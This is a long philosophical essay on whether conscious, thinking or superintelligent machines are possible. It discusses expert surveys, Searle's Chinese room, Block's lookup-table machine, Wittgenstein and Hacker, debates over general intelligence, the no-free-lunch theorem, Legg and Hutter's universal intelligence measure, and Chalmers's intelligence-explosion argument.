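Specialists in the subject are more confident that conscious machines are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports a median estimate of 90% from the 66 people who answered the question in early 2025, out of a sample of 67 that included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The most common answer was 100%. Those in favour mostly appealed to a link between consciousness and functional organisation, and some gave the gradual-replacement argument. The arguments against were that consciousness might need a biological basis, or that a theory nobody has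 thought of yet might rule out conscious computers. The median estimate that anyone will ever create a conscious machine was only 73%, partly because a catastrophe or a deliberate decision could prevent it. The organisers warn that the sample probably had too many people who already took the idea seriously.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, conducted in May 2024, of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. The researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI systems already had experiences was 1%, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's median estimates were 5%, 30% and 60%. When asked how likely it was that AI would *never* have experiences, researchers gave a median of 10% but an average of 29%, so a minority must have thought it very likely.

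Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI could match people at various tasks without having any conscious experiences. Most members of the public thought that it would need experiences to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list for which most of the AI researchers thought so. The researchers may be wrong, since they are not necessarily experts on what these tasks require.

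## Would a machine that only outperformed us be superintelligent?

Suppose most of the AI researchers in Dreksler and Caviola's survey are right that a machine needs no experiences to work as a therapist or write a complex book. Suppose also that a machine one day does these things, and everything else we use our minds for, far better than the best people. Some philosophers would still refuse to call it superintelligent. Searle would say it understands nothing, and Block would want to know how it produces its answers. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein would say we misuse the word "think" when we apply it to a machine.

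### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a man's hamburger arrives burnt to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant, we infer that he didn't eat it, even if the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could draw such conclusions too, from stored information about restaurants. Some people concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this by imagining that he did the computer's job himself:

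1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside pass him some Chinese writing, then a story in Chinese, then questions about the story.
2. A set of rules in English tells him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes.
3. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
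4. He still doesn't understand a word of the story.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program is not enough for understanding.

Searle assumes perfect performance in step 3 because he wants to show that a computer can perform perfectly without understanding. He says that the computer has zero understanding, whereas he has a partial understanding of German.

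Searle had already tried the example on several AI researchers, and those at Berkeley told him that the man in the room is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, it can't either. Searle adds that if we credit a system with understanding because it turns inputs into outputs by following a program, we may have to credit a stomach with understanding too.

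The answer about memorising is weaker than it looks, because part of a system can do things that the whole system can't. A laptop can run a simulation of an older computer, and the simulated computer may open files that the laptop's own software can't read. Searle considers whether the man contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that they are not remotely alike, since the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But someone who thinks the Chinese system understands the story will deny that this is all it knows.

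Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to the world. Searle points out that they thereby concede that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. He is still only matching shapes, and he thinks that neither he nor the robot understands anything. He says much the same about a program that simulates every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain, since a man could do that job by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes.

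In the paper that introduced the Chinese room, Searle says that a machine could obviously think: "We are precisely such machines." People often remember the argument as denying this. He says an artefact could think too, provided that its nervous system was sufficiently like ours. He allows that other chemical principles might also work, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. He denies only that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. Some researchers had predicted that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires. Searle objects only that this is no longer the theory he was attacking.

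He was still drawing such distinctions decades later. When Almond (2009) asked him in an interview whether a computer can think, he said it depends on what you mean by "computer" and "think".

### Searle on superintelligence

In "What Your Computer Can't Know" (The New York Review of Books, October 9, 2014), his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, 2015). He concluded that there was no real danger that they would rise up and kill us all by themselves.

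Searle was using "intelligence" in the mental sense, so this isn't a flat denial that superintelligence is possible. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Searle asks why appropriate behaviour isn't enough, and answers that for many purposes it is. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" He sets no limit on how many abilities could be added to that list.

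Searle also argued that computers don't compute by themselves. According to COVE's *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know" (2014)*, he distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as the fact that you are conscious, from facts that depend on an observer. On his view, a machine has added 2 and 2 only if someone takes its output to mean 4. If he is right, a machine that designed a vaccine would not really have designed anything until somebody interpreted what it printed, though the vaccine would work just as well.

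Searle argues that a machine could destroy us out of malice only if the malice were real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Even if both claims are true, a machine doesn't need malice to be dangerous. A chess program has no desire to win, in Searle's sense, but it can still beat you. Hibbard replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. MIRI makes a similar point by quoting Russell, whose main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that doesn't quite match what people value. Searle himself found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone in sight.

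Bostrom had tried to avoid this dispute by leaving consciousness out of his definition. MIRI reports that in a footnote he disagrees with Searle about whether a machine could have real thoughts, but considers the disagreement irrelevant. So in his review, Searle denies that a machine meeting Bostrom's definition would deserve to be called superintelligent or could be a threat on its own account, but he does not deny that such a machine could exist.

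### A table of every conversation

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than someone else.

He imagines a large team with a very large grant. They list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then works as follows:

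1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems to be a genius until you find out how he does it.

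The obvious objection is that the machine would be too big. Suppose people type with 30 symbols, which covers the alphabet, a space and a little punctuation. A conversation of 1,500 characters is about 250 words long, and the number of possible strings of that length is

30<sup>1500</sup> ≈ 10<sup>2216</sup>

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If each atom could store a whole string, we would run out of atoms when the strings were only 54 characters long, or about ten words.

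Most of those strings are gibberish, so the list of sensible conversations would be much shorter. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. He notes that the programmers could save a lot of space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each possible remark by the interrogator. But if the interrogator makes fifty of the hundred remarks, the tree still needs 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

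Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. If someone defined a bachelor as an unmarried man under nine feet tall, describing a ten-foot bachelor would refute the definition, even if no man could grow that tall. Block adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter is infinitely divisible, because something the size of a head could then hold unlimited information. The physics of black holes that encouraged Deutsch suggests that there is a limit to how much information can fit in a space that size.

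The computer scientist Stuart Shieber concludes in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that no machine could physically pass Turing's test by memorising the answers. He calculates how long a conversation such a machine could keep up, first from the age of the universe and then from the time it takes to communicate, which gives a shorter limit.

Both can be right. Block refutes the claim that intelligence is the same thing as sensible conversation. But if no table that size can exist, a machine that talks sensibly about everything for an hour must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so its behaviour may still be very good evidence of intelligence. A short test with predictable questions gives weaker evidence because a machine might have memorised the answers, which is the problem OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

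Dennett suggested a different repair, requiring the machine to produce its sensible replies without an explosion in the amount of searching it does. Block answers that this concedes his point, since whether a machine is intelligent would then depend partly on what happens inside it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that we don't need to look inside, because the machine's linguistic behaviour reveals that it isn't intelligent.

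Block's table is also a poor model of superintelligence. It contains only what its programmers thought of, so it could produce a new proof only if one of them had already found it, or by an incredible accident. A team of people with unlimited time might fill it with better answers than any of us could give on the spot. But its programmers would already have to be superintelligent for its answers to go far beyond what people could ever work out.

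Block also does not think that all machines are like toasters. He says that if engineers gave a machine general abilities to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. Unlike Searle, he thinks that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. But he doubts that a computer would be thinking if it predicted what you would say by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He suggests that it would only be doing physics, even when you were doing philosophy. He has similar doubts about simulating your neurons, so he objects to the emulation argument.

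### Does the word apply?

Searle and Block each say what a machine would need in order to think. Wittgenstein questioned whether discovering facts about machines could settle the issue. In section 360 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone protests that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein replies that this is not an empirical statement. He observes that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or resembles one.

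The philosopher Peter Hacker, who has written at length on the *Investigations*, develops this into an objection to talk of thinking machines. We learn to use the word "think" for living creatures that also want things, hesitate, get bored and change their minds. Hacker believes the word makes sense only against that background. On this view, someone who says "my laptop is thinking" is misusing the word, unless they only mean that the laptop is slow, whereas someone who says "my laptop is overheating" might be mistaken about the laptop. Hacker makes the same complaint about neuroscientists who say that the brain thinks, because he holds that thinking is done by the person rather than the brain.

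One reply is that people extend concepts all the time. When Turing was young, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Hacker could answer that stretching a word far enough gives it a new meaning. A computer has a "memory", but it doesn't recall its past as a person does. Similarly, saying that machines "think" in some new sense doesn't show that they think in the old one.

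But we don't always change the meaning of a word when we apply it to something unfamiliar. Rapaport quotes an example in which visitors from another planet impress us with their mathematics and poetry, though they contain only a seething mixture of gases. It would be absurd to read their poems and insist that they couldn't think. The visitors resemble us in how they behave, which may be all the resemblance that Wittgenstein required. However, since they are alive, Hacker could also accept that they think, so the example shows only that a thinker doesn't need a brain like ours.

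If Hacker is right, and "intelligent" works the same way as "think", then "machine superintelligence" is a contradiction in terms, and no engineering could produce it. This denies the possibility in the strongest sense, but it rules out very little about what will happen. English speakers don't say that ships swim, yet a ship still crosses the Atlantic faster than any swimmer. If machines outdid us at everything, we would just need another word for their ability, such as "shmintelligence", which one of the imaginary objectors in Block's paper uses when he asks why intelligence should be any better.

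### Why Chalmers measures behaviour

Chalmers avoids all three objections by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. By behaviour he means a system's physical outputs, such as the sounds it makes or the marks it prints. Somebody might say that only a being with a mind can give advice, but a machine without one could still print the same words, and printing them would count as behaviour in Chalmers's sense.

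The 1955 proposal that gave AI its name is a precedent for this. Rapaport points out that it described the problem as making a machine behave in ways we would call intelligent in a human.

A stipulated definition can be pointless even though it can't be false. If Chalmers had defined intelligence as weighing more than a tonne, he could easily have proved that superintelligent machines exist, but the proof wouldn't have mattered. He defined it by behaviour because behaviour would have the same effects on the world with or without a mind behind it. A machine's design for a cheap and deadly virus would be just as dangerous if the machine had no idea what a virus is.

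Counting dispositions as well as actual behaviour also deals with some of the cases in which performance misleads us. Jones plays like a grandmaster only while he has two grandmasters to copy. He would lose badly against one of them alone, so even by Chalmers's standard he is not a great player. The same goes for a program that has memorised the answers to one test. But Block's table would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator might have said within the hour, so Chalmers would have to call it intelligent, at least as a conversationalist. This result is odd, though it concerns a machine that nobody can build.

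For some purposes we do need the mental sense. Whether it would be cruel to switch a machine off may depend on whether it has experiences, and we cannot find that out just by counting the theorems it has proved. But Searle, Block and Hacker have given no reason to deny that machines could outperform us at nearly everything.

### Do present systems already have human-level intelligence?

In 2026 *Nature* published a Comment titled "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, it grew out of a year of discussions between four of the university's professors: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the AI researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. As summarised in *Turing cycles* (2026), a critical blog post, they start from Turing's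 1950 paper and argue that he would have accepted current AI as intelligent, because it can do many of the clever things that people do and the best systems are not confined to one kind of problem.

*Turing cycles* objects that Chen and his colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The blogger's larger complaint is about the question itself rather than their answer.

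Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make two criticisms in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. One is that current systems don't perform well enough. They say these systems are unreliable, depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes, and do worse when conditions differ even slightly from those of a test. They add that some programs have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. Block had made a similar point about a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychiatrist with a few simple tricks. The inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

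Anyone who measures intelligence by behaviour can accept this kind of criticism and test it. The evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it can cope with some kinds of novelty, though not that it is reliable. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also cite evidence that only a minority of firms get economically meaningful returns from AI. That might reflect the machines' limits, but firms can also be slow to use a good tool.

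Their other criticism is that behaviour is not decisive evidence of intelligence, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They mention pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the photographs were new to them. This didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else. The example is a good reason to test more than one ability, but we could discover the pigeons' limits by giving them other tasks, without looking inside their heads.

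Their main example has the same problem. In an experiment on judging whether news sources were reliable, language models often reached the same verdicts as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar outputs can hide different processes. But confident verdicts and refusals to give one are themselves outputs, so the experiment found a worrying difference in behaviour, not a hidden difference behind similar behaviour.

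They also appeal to the original meaning of AGI and cite the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, only what the agent achieves matters, so a machine that met it by methods unlike ours would be as intelligent as one that thought as we do.

We could find out how much of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence" by asking the critics whether a future system would have general intelligence if it were as reliable as a careful person and became cautious whenever such a person would. If they said yes, they and Chen's group would disagree only about how well today's systems perform, which better tests could settle. If they said no because of how the system worked, they would be agreeing with Block, and no test of performance could change their minds.

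## Can one system be more intelligent than another overall?

Two people can agree to measure intelligence wholly by performance and still disagree about whether any machine could be superintelligent, because they may disagree about which tasks count and how much. A chess program beats every human at chess but cannot comfort a child. If there is no correct way to weigh chess against comforting children, there may be no correct answer to whether the program or a parent is more intelligent. Several critics have concluded that "superintelligence" has no definite meaning.

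### Squirrels and acorns

Kelly gives the best-known version of this objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thinks intelligence has no single scale like loudness, though people often picture one with small animals at the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines far above them. If there were such a scale, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot and a whale by intelligence, and he says we have no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though squirrels are dim in other ways. Kelly expects machines' intelligence to differ from ours rather than surpass it overall.

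The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* why it is hard to compare systems overall by averaging their performance across tasks. Someone would have to list every type of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. One method might give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible method would give it a very different score. The choice of tasks is also suspect. If humans do well on the list, that is probably because humans drew it up and left out tasks we can't do, such as detecting electric fields in water or dodging softballs while hovering.

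Some comparisons hold despite these objections. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. Kelly's list of possible future minds includes one "capable of creating a greater mind", which is odd if no mind can be greater than another. He could answer that he means greater in some particular respect, but then a superintelligence could be greater than us in many respects at once.

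Kelly predicts that AI will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a tool that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, does nothing very well. After two hundred years of industry, he says, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs explain why a general tool usually loses to a specialised tool made with the same resources. But a superintelligence would only have to beat people, not the best specialised machines, and its makers could give it far more memory and energy than a brain has. They could also connect many specialised systems and add a program that passes each task to the right one. Kelly could reply that hard problems need several skills at once, and that choosing and combining specialists takes intelligence too. That may be a serious engineering problem,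 but it does not make the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

### Superman's physiology

*More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* is an exchange between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker that began from a similar doubt. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called *g*, for general intelligence. Because Pinker defends *g* as a measure of differences between people, Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin asked why *g* should stop making sense just beyond the highest human score.

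Pinker answered that *g* is only a statistical summary of how humans vary, like an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may also tend to be good at fencing and shooting, but that correlation doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could build a superathlete by extrapolating the score. Machines also don't show the same correlation between abilities. By the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, and other programs did very well on vocabulary tests and analogies, but none of them could cure cancer. Pinker thinks it makes no sense to ask what AlphaGo's IQ is.

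He is right that we can't carry *g* over to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can now score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't establish human-level AI. Pinker's argument still leaves open the possibility that one system is more intelligent than another overall. In the pentathlon, an athlete who beat another at all five events would be the better pentathlete however the judges added up the points, and whether or not her speed and her aim had a common cause.

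Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine a being that flies, sees through walls and lifts cars, but no single kind of physiology produces all these abilities, and machines use separate technologies for them. He called superintelligence "incoherent" in this sense, but granted that we could define it and would recognise it if we saw it.

Aaronson replied that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example. We would recognise a perpetual motion machine, for instance, although physics presumably rules it out. He would call a machine superintelligent if its understanding and insight exceeded those of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. He saw no reason in physics or logic why such a machine could not exist.

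In later replies, Pinker mostly questioned whether a machine that surpassed us at everything would be practical to build. He compared it to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s. He thinks we will almost certainly never have those, "not because it's physically impossible", but because they would be very hard to make and hardly worth having. Driving had turned out to be much harder for AI than he expected, and a machine that surpassed us at everything would have to master countless other tasks too. He also saw no economic reason to duplicate a whole human being.

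Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might ask why anyone would expect one "superpower" to provide such different abilities. He would be right that the device needed a century of work, but the idea was coherent. Computers have all these abilities because they can run any program. The example shows that differences between abilities are no evidence that one machine can't have them all, though it doesn't prove that one mechanism could produce every kind of intelligence. By the end, Pinker's objection had become much like Dennett's objection to a bridge across the Atlantic.

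### Undefined terms and human yardsticks

Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the singularity in New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that intelligence is notoriously hard to measure. One reader replied that Chalmers did define them. Chalmers defined all three in a paper he published the next year, but he did so by comparing the intelligence of different systems, so Pigliucci can still ask what is being compared.

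He thought we would need to measure intelligence quantitatively to tell AI from AI+, but we would only need to rank systems, just as we can find out which of two stones is heavier by putting them on a balance with no markings. AI++, however, has to be as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, and this does require some idea of distance. Chalmers assumes, for simplicity, that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. He admits that the choice of scale matters, because an argument for an intelligence explosion that works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive judgements, which will not satisfy anyone who shares Kelly's distrust of them.

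Chalmers finds a related objection in Dennett's *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), that any measure we devise will be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something we care about. For example, a machine that far surpassed us on a test of skill in medicine, science and persuasion might cure our diseases or persuade us to hand over our savings, even though the test would be unfair to dolphins.

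### Is anybody generally intelligent?

LeCun objects to the word "general". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised. He says that we are bad at chess, for example, because we can't remember enough of the possible continuations, and that robots still can't do what any cat can.

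Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are approximate Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was less troubled by how well people play chess than impressed that they had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

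LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and say that even if brains are, they have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that we seem general to ourselves because we don't notice what we can't do, and that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

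Hassabis's theoretical point is too weak to show who is more intelligent. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and with unlimited time and memory it could run any program the best supercomputer can. His point about inventing chess is better evidence of generality, because it concerns what people have done within their limits. LeCun can accept that point and still say those limits are narrow.

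Neither of them thereby denies that machines could surpass us. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that we can do, and also do useful things that we can't. They insist that a goal for the field must be feasible, so they presumably think this one is. They expect specialised systems to do best, so it might take many machines to achieve it. But a single system that had learned to far exceed us at all those things would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, whether or not it deserved to be called "general".

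### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that no search method does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

We can see why in a small case. Three closed boxes each contain a prize or nothing, so there are eight possible arrangements. You may open two boxes, and you win if you find at least one prize. Whichever box you open first, it contains a prize in four of the eight arrangements. Whichever box you open second, it contains a prize in two of the remaining four. So every strategy wins in exactly six of the eight arrangements.

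Now suppose that neighbouring boxes tend to be alike, so that the middle box never differs from both of the others. This rules out two arrangements, the one with a prize only in the middle and the one with prizes only at the ends. Opening the left and middle boxes now wins in four of the remaining six arrangements, but opening the two end boxes wins in five. The second strategy is now better than the first because the boxes follow a pattern.

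The real world is full of patterns. Bread that was nourishing yesterday, for instance, is usually nourishing today. A system that uses such patterns can do better on the problems that come up in practice. The tradeoff is that it does worse on problems without those patterns, most of which nobody will ever encounter.

If the theorem showed that no machine could be more intelligent than us overall, it would also show that we are no more intelligent overall than someone who guesses at random. Goldfeder and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They use the theorem against definitions that require AGI to be able to do anything computable, and add that a finite supply of energy, divided among infinitely many tasks, would leave almost nothing for each. That is a fair objection to those definitions, but a superintelligence only has to be good at the kinds of things people use their minds for.

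### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most ambitious attempt to measure intelligence without favouring humans is the one that Legg and Hutter published in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could generate, such as a maze with a reward for finding the exit or a chess game with a reward for winning. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight in the sum, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs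 20 bits.

These weights shrink fast enough to give a finite total, even though there are infinitely many environments. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here, because it depends on counting all problems equally. Since simple environments count for more, an agent that looks for simple patterns will tend to score better than one that doesn't.

Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition unfeasible because no finite system could be good at everything computable. But a measure can rank systems even if none of them could get a perfect score, just as we can compare runners by their times though nobody can finish a race in no time. The practical difficulties are more serious. No program can compute K for every environment, and Legg and Hutter said they would have to solve various practical problems before anyone could use the measure as a test.

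Another problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The chess environment has a very short program in a language with a built-in command for playing chess, and a much longer one in most other languages. To use the formula, we have to choose a *reference machine*, which in effect means choosing a language. Switching to another machine changes each K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But K is in the exponent, so even a 100-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

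In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer could run, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the highest possible. The ranking therefore depends on the reference machine, and the formula does not specify which one to use.

### Better at every task that matters

Three tasks are enough to show the effect of changing the weights. Suppose systems A, B and C get the scores below. The fifth column uses weights of ½, ¼ and ⅛ for chess, translation and diagnosis, as Legg and Hutter's formula would if the tasks had complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The last column reverses the weights.

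| System | Chess | Translation | Diagnosis | Total if chess counts most | Total if diagnosis counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8125 | 0.79375 |

System A is ahead of system B if chess counts most, but B is far ahead if diagnosis counts most. If we have no good reason to prefer one set of weights, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent overall. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about cases like this.

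C beats both of them under either set of weights. In fact it does so under any positive weights, because it is better at every task. If the weights are w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>3</sub>, C's lead over B is

0.55w<sub>1</sub> + 0.1w<sub>2</sub> + 0.1w<sub>3</sub>

which is always greater than zero. C's lead over A is always positive too. So we can define superintelligence as being far better than the best people at every task that matters, without putting all minds on a single scale.

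Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in nearly every field, so the weights could still affect which system ranks higher. Suppose C scored only 0.7 at diagnosis, below B's score. B would then come out ahead only if the weight on diagnosis exceeded the weight on translation plus five and a half times the weight on chess. Someone who cared about almost nothing but diagnosis might choose such weights. The fewer and smaller the exceptions to C's superiority, the more extreme the weights would have to be to put B ahead.

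We have to restrict the comparison to tasks that matter, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. However stupid an agent is, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. For instance, we could invent a game that pays players only for making the same chess blunders as A. No superintelligence could beat A at this game, but nobody would have any reason to care.

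People have to decide which tasks matter, so this definition is as human-centred as Dennett feared. It is also demanding, because if remembering where thousands of acorns are buried matters, we are not better than squirrels at everything that matters, although most of us would say we are more intelligent. Being better at every task is enough to make one system more intelligent than another, but it may not be necessary.

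A system can be better at a task than people are and still sometimes make silly mistakes at it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious to us, and they argue that such failures alone would not show a lack of general intelligence. If what matters is how many patients survive, a machine that saves many more than the best doctors do is better than those doctors, even if it occasionally makes an error that no doctor would.

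The word "far" is harder to define. For some tasks we can measure the gap, by comparing how many patients survive or how long a proof takes to find. For others, such as giving wise advice, we may be able to tell which system is better but not by how much. A claim that a machine is far wiser than any person will therefore be vaguer than a claim that it is far better at diagnosis. But the idea is still meaningful, just as "far taller" is, even if the exact margin is vague.

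### An explosion of particular abilities

Chalmers takes a similar approach in a part of his 2010 paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H, and makes three assumptions:

1. G is self-amplifying, which means that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G.
2. We can create a system with more of G than we have.
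3. H is a capacity that we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning. Suppose we build a machine that is 10% better at programming than we are. If the first assumption holds, that machine can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. After *n* steps, programming ability is at least 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times ours, which is more than a hundred times ours by the 49th step. To show that H also rises far beyond human levels, Chalmers needs a stronger version of the third assumption, which he gives in his formal statement: for any level of H, some level of G is enough to guarantee it.

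Chalmers had already mentioned G in his talk, and Pigliucci objected that he hadn't specified the quantity, the set of abilities it was connected to, or the connection itself. The paper does specify the connection, but it still leaves G open, much as an algebraic proof leaves *x* open, so anyone who uses the argument has to find a real capacity that satisfies the assumptions. Programming is a plausible candidate, but Chalmers doesn't prove that it qualifies. We would also need a sensible way to say that one programmer is 10% better than another, because the first assumption is about proportions.

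Pinker's point about *g* bears on the third assumption. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, so a machine could become a superb programmer and remain useless at making peace. Chalmers agrees that this is an open question for each ability, but adds that the connection need hold in only one kind of machine. It can also be indirect. Better designers may be no happier than their predecessors, but they might be better at designing happy machines.

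If the third assumption were false, improvements in programming would not automatically produce superintelligence. Engineers might still improve the other abilities separately and combine them in one system.

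## How far above the human level could a machine go?

The arguments from emulation, evolution and physics support only the claim that a machine could match human intelligence, so a person can accept them and still doubt that a machine could go much further. Chalmers therefore adds two steps. He argues that human-level AI would lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person, and that AI+ would lead to superintelligence.

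### Improving the method

His argument for AI+ is about how people might produce human-level AI:

1. If there is human-level AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. If they produced it by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will give them AI+.

Premises 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on premise 1. Programmers can improve almost any program. Researchers who reached the human level by machine learning could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and artificial evolution would leave similar room for improvement. Brain emulation is an exception, since a more accurate copy of an average brain would be no more intelligent than the original, but Chalmers thinks it would help researchers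 find an extendible method. For example, they could set large groups of emulated brains to work on the problem, or alter the emulations to make them more intelligent.

An opponent might claim that human intelligence is already at or near a maximum, or that greater intelligence is possible but humans can't create it.

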